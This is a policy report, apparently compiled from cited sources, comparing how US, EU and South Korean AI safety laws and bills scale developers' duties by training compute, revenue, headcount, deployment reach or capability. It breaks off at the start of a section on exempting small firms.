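# Should AI safety obligations scale with developer size, training compute or deployment reach?

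## What it means to scale a safety duty, and the quantities on offer

Laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) place heavier duties on some companies than on others. To decide which companies, a legislature needs a quantity it can measure. The six main candidates are a company's headcount, its revenue, its spending on developing a model, the computation used to train the model, the number of people who use it, and the model's results on tests of dangerous abilities. The choice determines which companies must publish safety plans, admit auditors and report accidents.

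Two companies show why the choice is hard. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, had just over 300 employees when Liu (2026) visited its office for the Chinese magazine *Renwu*. In July 2026 it unveiled the language model Kimi K3. The model ranked among the top three in the world by Moonshot's own figures and first in one independent ranking, according to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026). The company's income was then running at about $300 million a year (Curry, 2026, *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M*), which is little for a competitor of the largest American laboratories.

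The second company is a hypothetical but ordinary insurer with 50,000 employees and billions of dollars in premiums. A team of ten there is trying out a small language model that sorts claims letters.

In this report, a duty's *basis* is the quantity to which a law ties it, and its *threshold* is the value at which it begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. Risk can't be measured directly, so the basis is usually a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for risk. A threshold of 1,000 employees would cover the insurer, whose letter sorter could hardly help anyone build a weapon. This error is called *over-inclusion*. The same threshold would leave out Moonshot, which is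 an error of *under-inclusion* if Kimi K3 is dangerous. Some of each error is probably unavoidable, because most risks rise gradually, while a threshold takes effect at a single point.

### What the duties are

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. A safety framework is a document in which a company describes the dangers it tests its models for, the results that would worry it, and what it would then do. The leading companies already write such documents, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that they name dangerous capabilities that trigger stronger safety, security or governance measures. A duty to publish the framework lets outsiders hold the company to it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, lists regulators,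 users, and other developers who build on a model as possible audiences for disclosure.

Testing means checking, usually before release, whether the model can do something harmful, such as exploiting flaws in software. Incident reporting begins after release. Bommasani and colleagues note that a reporting law has to define which events count, what the report must contain, who must or may send it, and who receives it. They favor requiring developers to report and letting users report voluntarily.

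An outside audit goes further, since the company no longer assesses itself. The Illinois bill requires one every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Northern Public Radio, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares these auditors to financial accounting firms, in that they investigate a company and verify that it follows its safety protocols and the law.

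Two more duties are securing the model's weights and protecting its users. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Protecting users includes checking their ages and steering a suicidal person toward help.

These duties differ greatly in cost. Bommasani and colleagues argue that much of what a disclosure law requires already exists inside the company. Incident reporting costs nothing until there is an incident. An audit brings fees and takes up staff time every year. Defending weights against a foreign intelligence service takes specialist engineers, whom a small company may be unable to hire at any price. A single threshold between exempt and covered companies doesn't account for the fact that a developer might easily afford some duties but not others.

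### Who can owe them

Three parties can be involved when a model harms someone, and one company can fill all three roles. The *developer* trains the model. A *modifier* changes a trained model, most often by fine-tuning, which is a further and usually much shorter round of training on chosen examples. A *deployer* builds a product on the model and offers it to users.

A model's developer and its deployer are often different companies. Gordon recounts that in March 2026 the American company Cursor acknowledged that its coding assistant, Composer 2, ran on an earlier Kimi model developed by Moonshot. Cursor was the deployer, and programmers could use Composer 2 without having heard of Moonshot.

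Each party can do things that the others cannot. Only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it. The deployer knows who its customers are, including whether they are mostly accountants or mostly teenagers. A modifier may remove the developer's safeguards or add abilities that the developer never tested. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that lawmakers may want separate obligations for the original developer and for whoever changes the model later. The allocation remains unsettled even under the European Union's AI Act, the most developed regime. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI after training, cites Kontosis's criticism that the Act puts duties on developers and leaves accountability for harm at the point of use largely unresolved.

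### Two senses of proportionality

Nearly everyone in this debate wants regulation to be proportionate, but the word covers two ideas. The California report's definition includes both: obligations should be commensurate with risk, and organizations should have the resources to comply. A duty can scale with *risk*, meaning how much harm a developer could cause, or with *means*, meaning how much regulation it could afford.

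Older rules apply the two ideas separately. American law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million. This limit is based on the hazard, so a three-person workshop has to meet it just as a multinational does. Workplace-safety rules, on the other hand, excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs. This exemption is based on means, so a roofing firm of eight gets it even though it may well be more dangerous to its workers than an office of eighty.

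Size itself can also be a source of risk. Banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision from the Federal Reserve because the failure of a very large bank can cause other banks to fail. So we can't tell which kind of proportionality a rule's drafters had in mind just because the rule counts money or people.

Proportion to risk and proportion to means both imply heavy duties for a rich company with a dangerous model and light duties for a student with a harmless one. They conflict over the two companies above. If Kimi K3 is as dangerous as its rank suggests it might be, proportion to risk would place heavy duties on a company of 300 people, while proportion to means would not. The insurer could pay for any number of audits, but there is little reason to require one for its letter sorter.

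Each side of that conflict has a serious argument. People harmed by a model are hurt just as much when its developer is small. But a duty that a company cannot carry out protects nobody, and if it drives small developers out, it leaves the market to the largest ones. A legislature can ease the conflict, though not resolve it for every duty, by making compliance cheaper, for instance with a single well-designed reporting system and fewer duplicate filings, both of which Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

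A developer's means are harder to measure than they look. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. It was a small business by headcount, but it had enough cash that it could have bought a great deal of outside testing.

### Catastrophic and diffuse harm

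How much harm a developer could cause depends on the kind of harm. *Catastrophic harm* is a single event with mass casualties or very large damage. The US state laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The usual examples are a biological weapon built with a model's help and a cyberattack on a power grid. *Diffuse harm* consists of many separate injuries, none catastrophic on its own, such as those caused by sexual deepfakes, fraud, or a chatbot that encourages a vulnerable user to hurt himself.

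The California report draws a related distinction between misuse by malicious people and harm from wide adoption, such as faulty models making decisions about jobs or welfare benefits. This distinction differs from the previous one because misuse can also cause diffuse harm, as when someone uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of classmates.

One capable and ill-intentioned user may be enough to cause catastrophic harm, so a model with a thousand users could in principle be as dangerous as one with a hundred million. Diffuse harm, by contrast, is roughly the number of people exposed multiplied by the expected harm to each. For example, if the insurer handles a million claims a year and its letter sorter misfiles one in fifty, 20,000 customers wait longer for their money or never get it. A duty aimed at unfair treatment of customers might therefore reasonably cover the insurer,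 though a duty aimed at weapons should not.

### Training compute, inference compute and open weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a computer runs the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict each next one. It adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals.

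A common rule of thumb for models that use all their parameters on every token is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. This is just below 10^25, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those active parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), but that figure alone is not enough to calculate its training compute.

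*Inference compute* is the computation the model uses after training, each time it answers or acts. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from the model in the example takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, and about 45 billion such answers would use as much compute as the whole training run. Newer models can also write long chains of reasoning before they reply. If this one wrote 50,000 tokens of reasoning first, it would use about fifty times as much compute on a single question, and it would often do better on hard problems.

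A developer can thus obtain some capability after training ends. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capability while staying under a training-compute threshold: heavy inference, fine-tuning a smaller trained model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model. Every regime the paper compared ties duties to training compute, and none ties a duty to inference.

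A model's finished weights are a file that the owner can keep or give away. Users reach a closed model only through the company's app or a paid connection to its servers, so the company can refuse requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, such as Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released on July 27, 2026. Gordon explains that the licenses usual among Chinese developers let users run such models on their own machines and fine-tune them, and let other companies host them. Moonshot cannot recall those copies or see what people do with them. After such a release, a duty to keep the weights secret has no effect, and a duty to monitor users can fall only on whoever runs the copies.

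### The six bases

*Headcount* is the number of people a company employs. It is easy to understand, and it bears on whether the company has staff to do the required paperwork. But it covers the whole company, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that such measures may fail to separate a firm's AI work from its other work. The food-delivery platform Meituan, like the insurer, comes from another industry, but it launched a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters in June 2026.

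*Revenue* is what a company takes in from customers over a period, before costs. An American business with less than $500,000 a year is exempt from certain record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act. The period matters a great deal for AI companies. DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, earned about $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. By September its annualized revenue, which projects a recent rate of income over a full year, had reached $1 billion, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Under a law based on the previous calendar year, DeepSeek's revenue would have been only some $7 million. Headcount can change almost as fast.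 In June 2026 DeepSeek announced plans to at least double every department, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026).

*Development spending* is the money spent on making a particular model. A law has to specify whether that includes only computing or also salaries, data and failed experiments. As chips improve, a fixed sum also buys more computation each year.

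*Training compute* measures an input to the model, regardless of the company's size. The number of operations used in training serves as a proxy for danger, in roughly the way the Clean Air Act uses tons of pollution to stand for damage to health. Under that Act, a plant needs a permit if it emits, or could emit, more than 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant in some industries, or 250 tons in others.

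*Reach* is the number of people or businesses that use a model or a product built on it. The EU's Digital Services Act already regulates online platforms this way, and those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra scrutiny. A company that runs its own app can easily count its users, but the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people or businesses use it. A user who wants a recipe also counts the same as an employer screening job applicants.

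*Capability* is what the model can do, as measured by tests. Of the six quantities, it is the closest to the danger, at least where the danger is misuse, but a capability threshold requires agreement on which test to use and what score should cause alarm. Companies already set their own thresholds, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that they do so ad hoc, with limited justification, and that the results are often impossible to compare. Capability can also change while a company stays much the same. In October 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with additional training. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, it scored 64% on an independent index of cybersecurity skill. K3, three months older, had scored 41%.

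## What laws and bills count: the texts compared

None of the frontier-safety laws and bills below would cover the insurer with the letter sorter, despite its size. Legislators in the United States, the European Union and South Korea all start from training compute. Several add a financial test that applies only after a developer's model has passed the compute threshold. Headcount matters only for some of the relief the EU gives smaller firms. Deployment reach is a factor in the EU and South Korea, but not in California, New York or the main congressional bill.

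*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks. There is less agreement on which developers should have to write them.

| Law or bill | Basis and threshold | Duties above the threshold | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | Training compute above 10^26 operations; above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Secretary of Commerce |
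| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Training compute above 10^26 and computing cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, safeguards, outside audit | A state agency, for the compute figure |
| California SB 53 (in force), all frontier developers | Training compute above 10^26 | Basic transparency report, incident reports | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
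| California SB 53, "large" developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, confidential reports on internal use | As above |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | The same two tiers as California | Much as in California, with faster incident reports; "large" developers also file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs | Legislature, with yearly advice from the regulator from 2028 |
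| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Training compute above 10^26, with a "large" tier defined by money | Similar to California, plus a yearly outside audit | Legislature |
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25, as a presumption; or designation on other criteria | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
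| South Korea AI Basic Act (in force) | Training compute of 10^26 or more, plus conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident monitoring | Government, by decree |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced, July 2026), all frontier developers | Training compute above 10^26 | Transparency report, incident reports | Under Secretary of Commerce, upward only |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | The same, plus revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration | As above |
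| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | The same, with $5 billion and $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier | As above |

### How 10^26 became the American number

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought the figure into American policy. It required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the government on the training, their protection of the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The drafters evidently thought a much smaller model could be dangerous in some subjects. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had borrowed the 10^26 threshold.

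SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The cost condition would have loosened the law over time as computing prices fell. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a training run of just over 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million and the bill would apply. If the price fell to $1.40, the same run would cost about $97 million and the bill would no longer cover the model, even though it would be just as capable.

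*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill for a hearing that July, says SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training began, a means of shutting the model down, and outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. The same objection applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later.

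### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the working group whose report Bommasani and colleagues wrote. The legislature tried to carry out the report's recommendations in SB 53. The version that reached the Assembly committee in July 2025 used training compute alone to decide who was covered. Anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer" and had to meet every obligation in the bill.

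The committee then added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million. Its stated reason was to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. The condition ties obligations to a developer's resources, and the committee did not claim that a start-up's model would be safer.

The revenue threshold later rose to $500 million. In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis of *SB 53* (2025) listed this among the changes that the bill's supporters had accepted "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

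The amendments that raised the revenue threshold also split the duties into two tiers. As a result, the final law covers more developers than the committee's July version did, but requires less of most of them. For example, among developers with a model above 10^26 operations, one earning $80 million a year would have had no duties under the July version, but must now publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. One earning $300 million would have had the full set of duties and now has only the basic ones. One earning $2 billion keeps the heavier duties but no longer faces a future audit.

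The basic report is short and gives the model's release date, the languages it handles, its intended uses, any restrictions on them, and a way for the public to contact the developer. Every frontier developer, meaning any above the compute threshold, must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The more expensive duties apply only to large developers, which also exceed a revenue threshold. They must write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

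The definitions, as Counsel Stack, an online legal database, reproduces them, count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which the model earns rewards for good results) as well as for the original run. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by stopping the first run early and labeling the rest as something else. Revenue means the combined gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates, so a corporation can't avoid the $500 million threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary that sells nothing. But if a supermarket chain trained a frontier model, its grocery sales would also count toward the $500 million.

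The definition of a frontier developer also requires that the person itself has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the specification. A small company that downloads a model trained with 10^26 operations and briefly fine-tunes it therefore doesn't seem to become a frontier developer, regardless of how the fine-tuning affects the model's safeguards. The law puts its duties on the original developer and has no equivalent of the European rule for modifiers described below.

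Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models would fall below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, even though US government testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar American models. The example shows that the threshold exempts some models with a known safety defect. It doesn't by itself prove that a model below the threshold could cause a catastrophe, because a model can have weak safeguards without having dangerous abilities.

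The legislature was aware of the problem too. The July 2025 version required the attorney general to report promptly if "less well-resourced developers", or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, but he could not extend the law to them by regulation without a new act. In the enacted law's findings, the legislature still acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

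### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The act also covered a model *distilled* from a frontier model if the distilled model's own computing cost exceeded $5 million. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it picks up many of the larger one's abilities.

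The second route addressed a weakness of compute thresholds. A distilled model can inherit abilities that took 10^26 operations to create, even though its own training used only a small fraction of that. A $6 million distilled model counted as a frontier model under the 2025 act, but under the March 2026 amendments it counts only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations.

The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the 2025 article and substituted definitions nearly identical to California's. It widened coverage by removing the $100 million cost floor, so a developer that reaches 10^26 operations for less than that is now covered. It also narrowed coverage by defining "large" developers as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, as California does.

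New York kept some differences. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and pay a share of the regulator's running costs. Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium, is exempt, and so are accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research. These exemptions depend on the type of institution, not on any numerical threshold.

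Under the penalty clause, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue meets the compute threshold, so it must report an incident within 72 hours. But it falls below the revenue threshold, so the clause provides no fine if it fails to report.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement SB 53, count both New York's and Illinois's laws as frameworks that SB 53 inspired. Illinois went further on one duty by requiring the yearly outside audit that California had removed from its bill ten months earlier.

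### The European Union and South Korea

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower and uses it differently. A model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. It may then argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the heavier duties don't apply.

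The Commission can also act in the other direction and designate a model below 10^25. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on tests of capability, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
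- its reach among businesses, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

This list includes nearly every basis from the previous section except the size of the company. The EU can therefore correct both kinds of threshold error case by case, which California and New York cannot do. But this makes the EU's rules less predictable. A developer in California can work out from two numbers whether it is covered, while a developer in Europe with a capable model at 8 × 10^24 operations has to guess what the Commission will do.

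Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the legal provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, for example, a modifier takes on a provider's duties under this rule only if it uses more than 10^25. If the modifier can't find out the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25. By the guidelines' own account, few modifications met the test at the time. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less compute, so the rule misses most companies that could make a model more dangerous with little further training.

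The EU's relief for smaller firms mostly affects how they comply. Under the EU's standard definition, a small or medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to demonstrate compliance, lets these firms and "small mid-caps" (the next size up, with fewer than 750 employees) comply in simpler ways. Where the Code expects independent evaluators to examine a model, a small signatory can ask the Commission's AI Office for support, but its model is still classified as a systemic-risk model.

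The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would extend to small mid-caps several privileges that the Act gave only to smaller firms, such as simplified technical documentation. These privileges mostly concern AI systems in sensitive uses like hiring or credit. The proposal did not change the 10^25 presumption. European law therefore reduces paperwork based on a firm's headcount and turnover, but uses other measures to assess danger.

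South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The act ties its safety duties to training compute and leaves the threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26. Under the decree, a system must also use the most advanced technology and be capable of seriously and widely affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. Revenue and reach determine a separate duty. Foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea if they had a trillion won in total revenue the year before, or 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day. That threshold seems well chosen, since a regulator most needs a local contact at companies that many Koreans use.

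Laws on particular diffuse harms base obligations more on reach, as the EU's Digital Services Act does, or on the product itself, as American laws on companion chatbots do.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law. The most developed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte (R-California) introduced in July with Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as still pending in committee.

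The two sponsors started from an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to ArcaMax, that draft defined large frontier developers as California does, by gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The sponsors revised it over seven weeks of stakeholder feedback, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Under the new version, a developer is large if, over the preceding 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. That revenue threshold averages about $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of California's, so the spending threshold mostly determines which developers count as large.

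The bill defines that spending broadly to include development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation by the company and its affiliates, whether the payments are accounted for as expenses or investments. This spending reflects how much frontier work a company does more closely than total revenue does, though a company with a hundred harmless AI projects could also reach a billion dollars.

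Some invented companies show how far the two approaches diverge. Each has trained one model above 10^26 operations.

| Company | California and New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up: $20 million revenue a year, $1.2 billion AI spending over three years | Basic duties | Large |
| Retailer: $40 billion revenue a year, $300 million AI spending over three years | Large | Basic duties |
| Research laboratory with no product: $30 million revenue and $12 billion AI spending over three years | Basic duties | Basic duties |

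The FRONTIER Act's treatment of the retailer is reasonable if the purpose is to find the companies most committed to frontier work. Its treatment of the laboratory is harder to defend. Because the bill requires both revenue and spending, a company can spend any amount on frontier models and stay in the lowest tier as long as it sells little. The laboratory could surely afford an audit out of its $12 billion. Requiring either amount instead of both would cover the laboratory, but it would also cover the retailer.

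The FRONTIER Act would cover a fast-growing developer sooner than California's law does. A developer with heavy spending might see its revenue jump from almost nothing to $100 million a month in January. Under California's rule, it would count as large the following January, after taking in $1.2 billion. The FRONTIER Act requires a new calculation on the first day of each month, so the company would qualify on February 1 and have 90 days to publish its framework, once the act's initial one-year grace period has passed.

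The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives the clearest account of each tier's duties. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below. In the highest tier, a federally licensed private body, called an independent verification organization, would have continuing access to a very large developer's unredacted records and would judge whether its precautions were adequate. If that body concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

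The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. This emergency power covers every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier, which is proportionate to risk because an imminent catastrophe is equally urgent at a poor company. But the verifiers, who are best placed to warn the Secretary, assess only the very large developers. Large developers must report catastrophic risks from their models, while the smallest frontier developers need to report only incidents, so the Secretary might be late to learn of a danger at one of them.

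### The bills of late 2026

Those tiers come from the July text. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised that the full text would follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act two weeks later, and a group of House members published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act around the same time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found the same basic structure in all three: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of model evaluations and a power to block dangerous models.

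They differ mainly in what happens to a developer once it is covered. MONITOR would require approval before release. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies, whereas the other two rely on independent verifiers. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer under the newer bills could count as "large" under California law but not federal law, or the reverse, and would have to keep track of both thresholds. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing new frontier-safety duties of the kinds it covered, and its federal tiers would have largely displaced California's revenue threshold.

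Unlike the other texts, the SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. The government could then cap compute, which existing laws use to decide who must file reports.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, which *Politico* published in October. The draft reportedly sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, the same as the European figure, so it would cover models that fall below FRONTIER's threshold of 10^26. A lower threshold doesn't necessarily make a law stricter with the developers it covers, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER. Hashim also thought it arguably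 made a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than at present.

### Who may change a threshold

Any fixed threshold will go out of date, and the texts differ sharply on who may replace it. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, the attorney general could redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. In doing so, the attorney general had to consider similar thresholds in other laws, the views of interested groups, whether developers could tell in advance that they would be covered, how simple it was to determine who was covered, and whether outsiders could verify that determination.

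The last three explain much of the appeal of compute and revenue. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, and it knows last year's revenue, but it cannot know how a model will score on a test of weapons knowledge until the model exists. These are good administrative reasons for choosing a basis, but a quantity could satisfy all three and still be unrelated to danger.

The September amendments removed the attorney general's power. Instead, the Department of Technology will send the legislature recommended changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, which the legislature does not have to adopt. In Europe, the Commission can itself raise or lower the 10^25 figure unless the Parliament or the member states' Council objects.

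The July FRONTIER Act requires its regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce, to review the thresholds at least every two years and set each one at the level that best covers the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk while excluding the rest. Of the texts compared here, it states most clearly that a threshold should track risk, but it authorizes the Under Secretary only to increase the thresholds.

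The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, which can justify opposite changes to the threshold. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and a regulator who wanted to keep covering it would have to lower the threshold to a quarter of its value. Cheaper hardware lets more companies reach 10^26, including some whose models are by then quite ordinary, which is an argument for raising the threshold. The Under Secretary could only raise it, so he could not respond to better algorithms.

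One argument for the restriction is that companies making investments over several years want assurance that an agency won't suddenly extend a costly regime to them. Congress could still lower the numbers by passing a law, but how much that helps depends on how quickly it would act. AEI defends mandated transparency by arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A compute threshold written into a statute is also a prescriptive rule, so the same reasoning suggests that somebody should be able to raise or lower it.

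### What the drafters were aiming at

The sponsors of these laws have described their aims in ways that mix risk with developers' resources. In a release from his office, Rep. Obernolte promised oversight of "the largest developers and most advanced models". His cosponsor Scott Franklin argued that not every developer should face the same regulation and praised the bill for focusing on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). New York's legislature declared in its bill that developers should take care in proportion to the scale of foreseeable risks, but it tied the bill's main duties to revenue.

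The drafting history shows more clearly than the speeches which thresholds were meant to spare small companies and which were meant to track risk. California added its revenue threshold to spare start-ups and raised it to meet opponents' concerns. The committee's list of amendments includes no new finding about the danger of models from companies earning between $100 million and $500 million. The $500 million figure, which New York then copied, is best understood as a political settlement about who should bear the heavier duties. The compute threshold is more plausibly about risk, because the drafters chose it to identify the most capable models. Whether it does identify them is an empirical question that can't be settled by reading the statutes.

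Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. They count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages those risks for years. That choice also determines where the evidence comes from. The law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but only encourages reporting for models below 10^26 operations. As a result, the Department of Technology will have the least information about models just below the threshold when it considers whether the threshold is too high.

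## Theory: when a measurable quantity tracks risk

Part of the argument about thresholds can be made without data on AI, because it depends only on how harm arises and what compliance costs. Economists and lawyers worked out much of it decades ago for factories and power stations.

### Two parts of expected harm

The harm to expect from a model in a year is the sum of a diffuse part and a catastrophic part:

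expected harm = (number of uses × average harm per use) + (damage the model makes possible × chance that somebody with access, or the model itself, causes it)

The diffuse part of the harm resembles pollution. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, models a firm's harm as the harm per unit of output times its output. If a chatbot holds 200 million conversations a year and causes an average of two cents of damage in each, the diffuse part is $4 million a year.

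The catastrophic part is zero if the model gives nobody the means to cause a catastrophe, however many people use it. If it does give them the means, the number of people with access matters. If each user independently has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of deliberately causing a disaster, the yearly chance of disaster is one in a million with 1,000 users and almost 10% with 100 million. Real users aren't equally dangerous, so a model with few users isn't necessarily safe. An unreleased model can still have a catastrophic part, since employees can misuse it, thieves can copy it, and it might do damage on its own.

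Only two of the six bases, capability and reach, appear in the formula. Capability determines how much damage the model makes possible and affects the harm per use. Reach determines the number of uses and the number of people with access. Training compute can track risk only to the extent that it predicts capability. Development spending is a less direct measure because it pays for the compute. Revenue roughly follows the number of uses when customers pay for each one, but a developer that gives its model away may have millions of users and no revenue.

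Headcount is not a factor in either part, though it could affect risk indirectly through the care a company takes. The direction of that effect is unclear. A company with 5,000 employees is more likely than one with 50 to have a safety team, so a large headcount could be a sign of lower risk per model.

A law that uses one basis for both parts will therefore fail in predictable ways. A threshold based on the number of users would miss a dangerous model that its developer still uses only internally, and a compute threshold would miss an image generator that took little compute to train but that millions of people use to make sexual pictures of acquaintances.

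### Fixed costs and the case for exempting small firms

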